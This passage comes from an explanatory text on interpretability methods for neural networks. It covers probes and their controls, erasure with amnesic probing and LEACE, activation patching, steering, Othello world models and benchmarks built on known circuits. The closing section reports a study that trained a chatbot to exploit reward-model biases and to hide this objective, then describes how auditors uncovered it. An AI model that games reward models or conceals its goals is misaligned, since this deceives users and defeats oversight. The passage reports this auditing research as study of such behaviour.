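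To turn the distances back into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each new sentence so that the total distance was as small as possible. With hidden states from the larger version of BERT, this method got up to 82.5% of the links right. Linking each word to the next one got 48.9%, and the best baseline, which passed word embeddings through an LSTM layer with random weights, got 59.8%. Accuracy stopped improving once the output of *B* had somewhere between 64 and 128 numbers, compared with 1,024 in a hidden state.

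BERT was trained without syntax trees, so the result is good evidence that end-to-end training can produce something like the intermediate steps that people used to build by hand. But the probe was trained on thousands of trees, and Hewitt writes that this "should cause some discomfort scientifically". With enough training, a probe might learn to find a property that the model itself never learned to represent.

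### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang measured this risk in 2019 with what they called control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always have label 37. A language model can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up after it was trained. A probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

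They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on random labels

The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the first layer above the word embeddings in ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Some probes were linear, and others had a hidden layer, an extra layer of units between the input and the output.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
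|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A second hidden layer made almost no difference. On a harder task, finding each word's parent in the syntax tree, the probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

The larger probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear one on parts of speech, and its score on random labels shows that it could have memorized a great many words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, though this doesn't prove that the probe memorized words on the real task. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made memorizing harder and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to discourage memorizing by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

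Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer above the embeddings than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to identify words, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

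Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. They don't fit our probe at "cabinet" as they stand, because the word there is always the same, but we could give each subject noun a random label instead. Testing the probe on new subjects, as suggested above, is a simpler safeguard, because a memorized list of nouns doesn't help with nouns that aren't on it.

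### Counting the effort

A probe's final accuracy also doesn't show how much effort was needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort in bits. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob both have a model's hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, an ideal code needs −log₂(*p*) bits to send that label, so a confident and correct probe makes the message short. But Bob also needs the probe, and a more complicated probe takes more bits to send.

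One way to count both costs is the online code. Alice sends a small block of labels without any help. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With *K* possible labels and *t* examples in the first block, the total is

length = *t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | hidden state)

where each *p* comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

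Suppose we have 1,000 texts, each with a singular or plural subject. Sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits. If the hidden states represent grammatical number clearly, a probe might need only 10 examples before it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.15 bits per label. The total is then about 160 bits. If number is harder to extract and the probe performs at chance until it has seen 500 examples, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so testing their accuracy after training would not distinguish them.

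Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with random labels on ELMo, using a large probe with two hidden layers. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But with the online code, the random labels took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000. On the first layer above the embeddings, the difference was larger, with 515,000 bits for the random labels and 96,000 for the real ones. They also tried ten sizes and designs of probe on the word embeddings. In eight of them, accuracy was higher on the random labels, but the description length was always shorter for the real ones.

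They also compared ELMo with a copy that kept its word embeddings but had random weights above them. A probe for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model's first layer and 95.7% on the copy's, which seems a small benefit from training. The description length, measured with the online code, was 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 for the copy. Description length is more informative than accuracy here, and researchers can compute it by training an ordinary probe several times on growing amounts of data.

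### Can hidden states contain more than the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the whole debate rests on a confusion. If probing is supposed to measure how much information hidden states contain about a property, they say, then the right quantity is mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property *T*, such as a word's part of speech, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the hidden states *R* and can do unlimited computation with them. The argument then goes as follows:

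1. The model computes its hidden states from the sentence and nothing else that varies. Computation can lose information about a property but cannot create any, so the hidden states contain at most as much as the sentence.
2. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same hidden states. In principle, one could therefore work backwards from the hidden states to the sentence, so they contain at least as much as the sentence.
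3. So they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and we can know this without training a probe.

Control tasks also seem misguided on this view. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and hidden states that encode the property. They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is an important part of knowing a language.

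The argument is valid, and it shows that a common description of probing results, "BERT contains information about syntax", is true but uninformative. The sentence itself also contains that information, and so does a model with random weights, as long as different sentences still get different hidden states.

However, their own experiments show that, in practice, probes do not reliably measure how much information a representation contains. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT's hidden states in only five languages. In Turkish, it was 0.13 bits lower. Perfect probes could not produce this result, because a hidden state also reveals which word it belongs to, and a static vector reveals nothing more than that. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative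 results to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and conclude that future work should define how easy a property is to extract.

Comparison with static vectors is an alternative to control tasks that changes the probe's input instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two controls equivalent, in theory and in experiments, as long as both are random. Researchers also disagree about what probing is for, and that disagreement matters more than the choice of control.

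### Information a simple probe can use

Hewitt accepts the mathematics but rejects the premise that probing should measure mutual information. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, since someone with unlimited time could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the original. A language model may do something similar to decryption, turning information that was hard to get from the text into a form from which a simple method can extract it.

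Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information. The researcher first chooses a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the best probe in that family can achieve:

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*)

*H*_V(*T* | *R*) is the lowest average of −log₂(*p*) that any probe in the family V can achieve when predicting the label *T* from the hidden state *R*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. *H*_V(*T*) is the same quantity for probes that get no hidden state. If V contains every possible function, the difference *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*) equals the mutual information between *T* and *R*.

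Usable information can grow as a model computes. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the subject is plural when exactly one of them is 1. All four combinations are equally common. The two numbers settle the question completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the best a linear probe can do is to give both labels a probability of one half every time. The usable information is 0. If the next layer adds a third number, the product of the first two, a linear probe can compute

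*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₃

which is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. The usable information is now 1 bit, although the mutual information has not changed.

This is a convincing answer to Pimentel and colleagues, and it explains the preference for linear probes. Like a linear probe, the next part of a transformer starts by multiplying the hidden state by weights and adding up the results, so the model's later layers can readily use any property that a linear probe can read, whether or not they do. But every result now depends on the chosen family of probes. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that the model can use.

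The same framework helps compare ELMo's layers. In conditional probing, one probe receives both the word embedding and the hidden state, another receives only the word embedding, and the difference in their performance measures what the hidden state adds. An ordinary comparison gives each probe only one of the two. By that measure, the first layer adds 0.20 bits about broad parts of speech and the second adds 0.16. With conditional probing, they add 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that the word embedding already supplied.

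### Predicting hidden states from properties

Probing accuracies for two properties don't show which property is more important to the model. In wav2vec2, a model that processes speech, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These are different tasks with different numbers of possible answers, so the scores don't imply that the speaker's voice shapes the hidden states more than the speech sounds do.

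Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe starts with a list of properties, such as the speaker, the sounds, the word and its part of speech, and predicts all the numbers in the hidden state. They measure its error as the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the probe fails to predict. Then they remove one group of properties, train the probe again and see how much the error grows:

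contribution of a group = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with everything

The contributions are all shares of the same variation, so a researcher can compare them. In the standard version of wav2vec2, the speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity, although the two accuracies suggest the opposite. In a version tuned to recognize speakers, the last layers depended almost entirely on the speaker, yet an ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from them with fair accuracy.

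The method also helps with correlated properties. An ordinary probe for parts of speech may merely recognize words. If so, the encoding probe should do equally well with the words alone as with the words and grammatical properties together. When Shen and colleagues tested this on BERT, removing the grammatical properties increased the error even though the probe kept a static embedding of each word. BERT's hidden states therefore reflect grammar as well as words, though the words contributed more.

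A property that accounts for little of a hidden state's variance can still be important. In the plotting example, the subject's number accounts for only 1/14 (7%) of the variance, yet a linear probe could decode it perfectly. Similarly, in the J-lens experiments, a part of a vector with little of its variance could strongly affect the model's answer. The encoding probe measures how much of a hidden state a property accounts for, which can differ greatly from how much the model's output depends on that property. The result also depends on which properties the researcher includes and how detailed the description of each one is, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking them.

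### Probes that choose a few neurons

Researchers have also trained probes to detect hallucinations, false answers that a model gives as if they were true. Some of these probes are sparse, meaning that they use only a few neurons. A short list of neurons would be useful because people could study each one and perhaps switch it off. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported finding such "H-neurons". In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) then looked for them in two open-weight Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

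They had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions where all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained a linear probe on measurements of all 348,160 feed-forward neurons, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This penalty, which ContextCite also uses, pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights are the ones the probe selects.

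The probes worked with very few neurons. For Gemma, nine neurons were enough to score 0.81 on general trivia, eight to score 0.97 on biomedical questions, and four to score 0.63 on questions from web searches. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the researchers left out every question that the model got right only some of the time. The remaining questions may also differ in other ways, such as how obscure their topics are, and a probe could detect those differences.

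The choice of neurons was much less reliable than the scores. Cavus and colleagues retrained the Gemma probes on random resamples of the same data and compared the selections. On average, two selections shared between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either, depending on the questions. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had activations that correlated strongly with those of some neuron the probe had left out.

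Such correlations explain the instability. Suppose two neurons have nearly identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 4 on them. The penalty is 4 whether all the weight is on one neuron or each gets 2, so chance variation in the data determines which neuron stays. A penalty on the squares of the weights would be 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, so it spreads the weight over both. When Cavus and colleagues used that penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection was among them.

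Which "hallucination neurons" a single sparse probe identifies depends partly on chance, even if the probe detects hallucinations well. The probe for web questions and the probe for biomedical questions shared no neurons, but the web probe still scored 0.81 on the biomedical questions without further training.

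## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can recover information that has no effect on a model's output. Suppose the hidden state of a toy model has only two numbers. The first, *h*₁, is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second, *h*₂, is 1 for formal writing and −1 for casual writing. The model chooses between "are" and "is" with

p(are) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 4*h*₁

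A probe can perfectly distinguish formal from casual texts using *h*₂. If we set *h*₂ to 0 in every text, the probe does no better than chance, but the probability of "are" remains 0.98 for plural subjects and 0.02 for singular ones. The model therefore doesn't use formality to choose the verb, even though the probe can decode it.

Training a probe doesn't involve the model's output, but Belinkov notes that early probing studies largely assumed that models use what probes find.

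### When the probe does better than the model

The French for "I owned a car" is "Je possédais une voiture", in a tense that presents the past as ongoing, but "I owned a car for two years" needs "J'ai possédé", which presents it as completed. The English verb is the same in both, so a translation system has to infer the French tense from the rest of the sentence. In *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) trained a classifier on a neural translation system's hidden states for English sentences. The classifier predicted the tense of a reference translation with 91% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common tense. The system's own translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. They conclude that the system loses some of the information while writing the French sentence, probably because it also has to choose and order all the words.

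The real gap may be smaller. Only 143 of the 2,000 translations used the opposite tense from the reference. Another 276 counted as wrong, apparently because they used some other tense or a wording the automatic check didn't recognize. The classifier could not make that kind of mistake because it had only two possible answers.

A probe can also decode a property that did not help the model with its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Most of the information came from the networks' pretrained word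 embeddings. When the embeddings were initialized randomly instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, whether or not tense was useful for the task.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" later in a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect it with accuracy far above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information. Apparently, a large network has enough capacity to keep it, and nothing in training removes it.

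*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger gap in recent language models. Eight models answered yes-or-no questions about fictional situations, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that follows from the text at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 52.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

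Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B got 26.3% of the plain yes-or-no questions right, but 98.8% when it chose between two labeled options, one for each direction of cause and effect. So a model may use information for one kind of question and not for another. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincided with the format of the questions, which may have made the probe's task easier. On one better-controlled set of questions, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B were both always right, so that set shows no gap between them.

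### Erasing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.
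4. Let the model continue from the edited hidden states, and measure how much worse its predictions are.

If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the second step computes

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

For example, with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), the dot product is 2 and the edited state is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with *w* is 0, so this probe no longer gets any information from it.

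Any damage to a hidden state can make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested how well BERT predicted words from its final hidden states. Its accuracy before any erasure was 94%, which is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the text.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasing | Word prediction after erasing it | Word prediction after erasing random directions |
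|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, such as subject | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Word class, 45 types | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Word class, 12 types | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases quite well, yet erasing this information did not make BERT less accurate at repeating a word it could see. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and repeating a visible word takes hardly any grammar. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing phrase boundaries had a small effect, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for erasing random directions.

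The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret for a different reason. The procedure removed 738 directions from hidden states with only 768 dimensions, which left almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

### Erasing less with LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase much less. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the property. An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. Their method, LEACE, does this with the smallest possible change to the hidden states, measured by average squared distance:

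*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average hidden state over all texts. The matrix *W* rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from *h*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values, such as singular and plural.

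A small example shows why the rescaling helps. Let *n* be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and let *t* be a number for the topic, unrelated to *n* and 0 on average. Suppose the hidden state is (*n* + *t*/2, *t*). A text with *n* = 1 and *t* = 2 has the state (2, 2). The singular and plural averages differ only in the first number, so the simpler formula sets that number to 0 and gives (0, 2). LEACE gives (1, 2), which removes *n* but keeps the topic's contribution to the first number.

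Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with this method in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Erasing the 12 word classes lowered accuracy by 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study and 21 when they repeated the older method. Erasing grammatical role lowered it by 7 points instead of 87. Random erasure of the same size lowered accuracy by less than half a point in both cases, so BERT does use these properties, though much less than the first results suggested.

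The errors also support this. Removing word class lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 points but did not change accuracy on verbs. In the original study, BERT similarly replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". There are few determiners, so knowing that the next word is one narrows the candidates far more than knowing that it is one of thousands of nouns.

LEACE erases only what linear probes can use. Two groups can have the same average but differ in a way that a more complicated probe, or the model's next layers, could detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can still rank the groups. Suppose every singular text scores 0, while plural texts score −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a plural text scores higher than a singular one 75% of the time. If erasing a property with LEACE has no effect, the model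 might still be using it in a nonlinear form.

### Copying "key" into "keys"

Erasing shows what happens when information is missing. Researchers can also replace it with different information, by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. This is known as activation patching. For our example, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save the hidden state at "key" after a chosen layer.
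2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet" up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state at "keys" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is".

Suppose again that the odds of "are" against "is" are 20 to 1 after "keys" and 1 to 10 after "key". We can measure how much of this difference the copied state accounts for:

share = [ln(original odds) − ln(odds after copying)] / [ln(original odds) − ln(odds after "key")]

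If copying after layer 5 changes the odds to 1 to 8, the share is 96%, and the model now prefers "is" even though the text still contains "keys". If copying after layer 20 leaves the odds at 18 to 1, the share is 2%. These results would suggest that the model had passed the subject's number from "keys" to later words between the two layers. We could check by copying the state at "cabinet" instead, which should have little effect in early layers and a large effect in later ones.

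Copying the state before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the text. Copying it in later layers shows where the model holds the information at each stage, which changing the text cannot do.

The copied state contains everything that distinguishes "key" from "keys", including spelling and how common each word is. Copying the state from another plural noun, such as "locks", is a useful control. If the state at "keys" affects the verb only through grammatical number, the model should still prefer "are".

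Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the hidden state of the last token with one from a matching question whose answer agrees with common sense. The model then answered 57% of them correctly, well above the results when they copied in a random state or the question's own state. But they replaced the state after layer 27, just before the end of the model, where it has to contain most of what determines the next word. The copied state may have already contained the answer to the matching question, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have used the information it already had.

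### Pushing a hidden state in one direction

A smaller intervention adds a chosen direction *d* to the hidden state:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Steering adds a direction, scaled by a number α, to the model's hidden state. The direction could be the average hidden state for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones. If the model uses this direction, a positive α should make "are" more probable and a negative α should make "is" more probable.

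Giulianelli and colleagues used their probes for grammatical number to choose the direction. After their LSTM had read the subject, they stopped it and compared the probe's prediction with the correct label. For a linear probe with weights *w*, the correction they applied amounts to

*h*′ = *h* + 0.5(*y* − *p*)*w*

where *y* is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and *p* is the probability of "plural" according to the probe. If the subject is plural and *p* is 0.2, they add 0.4*w*. If the probe is already nearly certain of the right answer, they add almost nothing. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

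This correction raised the share of sentences with the right verb form from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical but meaningless sentences. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the correction "suggests" was clearly more probable. Predictions for the words between the subject and the verb barely changed. The method can't improve a model that has to work on its own, because the researchers had to supply whether the subject was singular or plural. But it is good evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads, because a direction that affected only the probe would not have changed the verb several words later.

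The results of this study and amnesic probing are compatible, although Belinkov describes the two studies as reaching opposite conclusions about whether probes identify features that models use. One model used its representation of grammatical number, while another made little or no use of phrase boundaries at the point where the researchers erased them. Belinkov also cites a study in which models' predictions tended to be consistent with properties that were easy to extract. A successful probe is therefore a good reason to test whether the model uses a property, but it doesn't show that the model does.

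Steering along a direction may not control a model's answers, even if its output depends on that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang erased the main direction that distinguished questions from versions with cause and effect swapped. This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions by 96%, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving the hidden state along the main direction changed the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 points.

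### Editing an Othello board

The board game Othello provided one of the best-known tests of whether a network uses what a probe finds. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A player has to know the color of every disc to know which moves are legal.

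In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and the network learned to predict the next one. It was never given the rules or shown a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so a quarter of all possible games were missing from its training data. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

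They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, which was not much better than their results on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares for the trained network, compared with about 26% for the random one. The trained network's hidden states therefore encoded the state of the board, but apparently not in a simple form.

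To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it by gradually adjusting the hidden state until the probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the other color. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they could compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. A single edit was unlikely to work because later layers would draw information about the original board from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen one onward. They found that the edited board could control the network's predictions, even though the moves in the input stayed the same.

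The linear probes had failed because of the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the same network represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The turn changes after nearly every move, so the direction for "mine" means black at one point and white at the next. To detect "black", a probe would have to combine whether a disc is "mine" with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute this exclusive "or". With labels relative to the current player, linear probes worked well, and simple vector addition was enough to change the network's moves.

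Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. Without labeled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the board representation was a quirk of one network, although the edits are stronger evidence that a model uses the board than any such accuracy.

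### Damage and unfamiliar states

An intervention that erases one property can destroy others, as the older method did with BERT. Erasing the same number of random directions shows whether the damage depends on which directions the researchers removed or only on how many. But it can't show whether the chosen directions also encoded a related property, such as a word's position in the sentence.

Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control. They gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property and retrained only its output layer. If the erasure had removed only that property, BERT's accuracy should recover. For the 12 word classes it rose from 62% to 97%, but for grammatical role it reached only 74%, so erasing grammatical role had removed other information too. Even a full recovery is not conclusive, because the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for other losses.

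An edited hidden state may also be unlike anything the model has encountered. Belrose and colleagues erased word class from every layer of several language models. LLaMA-7B's error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They take this as strong evidence that the models rely on word class. But Pythia-12B's error rose to 3.20, which is higher than the 2.66 that a model would score by predicting from token frequency alone. Losing word class can hardly make a model worse than that, so part of the increase probably comes from hidden states that the later layers could not handle.

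Copying a state from a real run reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the state from "key" ends up next to hidden states that the model computed after reading "keys". A researcher can also check, as Giulianelli and colleagues did, that the model's other predictions stay about the same.

### Backups and dormant pathways

An intervention may have no effect because the model has the same information elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues erased word class from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had recovered most of the missing information, perhaps from neighboring words or from nonlinear traces left by the erasure. Someone who looked only at BERT's output could have concluded that the early layers' information about word class was useless.

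Belrose and colleagues got around this by erasing the property in every layer. They went through the layers in order, fitting each eraser to the hidden states computed after all the earlier erasures. Erasers fitted to the unedited model could have missed information that came back in a different form. Applying the older method to every layer reduced a model's output to gibberish, because the damage added up from layer to layer.

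The opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Let us add a third number, *h*₃, to the toy model. It is 0 for every ordinary text, but the output would respond if it changed:

*z* = 4*h*₁ + 8*h*₃

Suppose a researcher thinks that the direction (0, 1, 1) represents formality. This looks right on ordinary texts, because *h*₃ is always 0 and the position along the direction depends only on *h*₂. A formal text with a plural subject has the state (1, 1, 0). The researcher moves this state along the direction to the position of a casual text and changes nothing else. The state becomes (1, 0, −1), so *z* falls from 4 to −4, and the probability of "are" drops from 0.98 to 0.02. The experiment seems to show that formality controls the verb, but formality never does so when the model reads real text.

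Copying the whole hidden state from the casual text would reveal the mistake, because the state would become (1, −1, 0), *z* would still be 4, and the verb would not change. The researcher could also have checked whether *h*₃ ever varies between formal and casual texts.

A convincing test of the cabinet sentence would therefore copy the whole state from "key" to "keys" and, separately, only the direction for grammatical number. If both copies change "are" to "is", the first result makes a dormant pathway unlikely, and the second makes it unlikely that some other difference between the two words changed the verb.

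## How can an explanation be checked?

If both copying experiments on the cabinet sentence succeed, they support the explanation that the model matches the verb to the subject's number. But nobody can look up whether this is right, because training produced the mechanism and no one wrote it down. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that this also makes the methods hard to judge. To test whether a method can tell true explanations from false ones, researchers need models whose true explanations they already know.

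Explanations published by human experts are a poor standard for judging new ones, because they may be incomplete and an AI system that has read them may repeat them. For this reason, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, left out a famous circuit when they tested how well AI agents explain parts of a network.

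Researchers have three main indirect ways to check an explanation. They can plant an answer in a model and see whether a method finds it, run the method on an untrained network, or test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

### Networks built around a known program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues made 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most of these started as short programs for tasks such as counting or sorting. A tool called Tracr can convert a program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike in a trained network. The researchers therefore trained new networks to follow the same steps as the programs:

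1. Assign each step of the program to one component of the network.
2. Run the program on one input, but replace the result of one step with its result for another input.
3. Make the same replacement in the matching component of the network, and adjust the weights so that the two outputs agree.
4. Make replacements in the unassigned components too, and adjust the weights so that the output doesn't change.

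Without the last step, the networks did part of the work outside the intended circuit.

The researchers then ran five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing. An earlier comparison using circuits worked out by hand had found no significant difference between the two. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. This test may be unfair to gradient-based methods, because the special training seems to have left these networks with unusually small gradients.

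Khan and colleagues gave AI agents 84 of these circuits, with 163 components to explain. The agents proposed a role for each component and tested it with interventions. The best agent chose the correct role out of five for 79% of the components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Another agent described 83% of the overall tasks correctly. The agents' written descriptions of single components were weaker, with average scores of at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

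Tests on known circuits have also revealed a problem with a popular score. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually leave it intact and replace the signals from the rest of the model with signals from another text, averages or zeros. The circuit scores high if the output stays nearly the same. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped components of known circuits for others to make pairs of equal-sized circuits, which they then compared. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new inputs.

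When zeros replaced the original signals in one of the small networks, the circuit that did worse on new inputs scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, it matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average. Using signals from other texts caused fewer such errors, but the worse circuit still scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs when four automatic methods proposed circuits for language models. Some disagreement is natural, because the score compares whole probability distributions, while the test on new inputs counts only matching answers. However, restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of 100 errors that the researchers selected for this test, so the unfamiliar signals were part of the problem. Deleting words from a text can mislead for a similar reason.

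Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. The planted directions were random, and real features may be arranged in a way that makes them easier or harder to find. Still, the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

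### Auditing games

Planting a hidden objective in a chatbot is more realistic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to give answers that reward models would score highly, even when users would dislike them. Reward models are the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers first trained the chatbot on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They then trained it on conversations that exploited 47 of these biases, and it began to exploit the other five too. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

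Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | Sparse autoencoders | Both found the objective through features related to reward models' preferences |
| One team | The training data and full control over the text the model continues, but no sparse autoencoders | Found it by starting the model's answer with an invented private note |
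| One team | Ordinary access through the company's interface | Did not find it |

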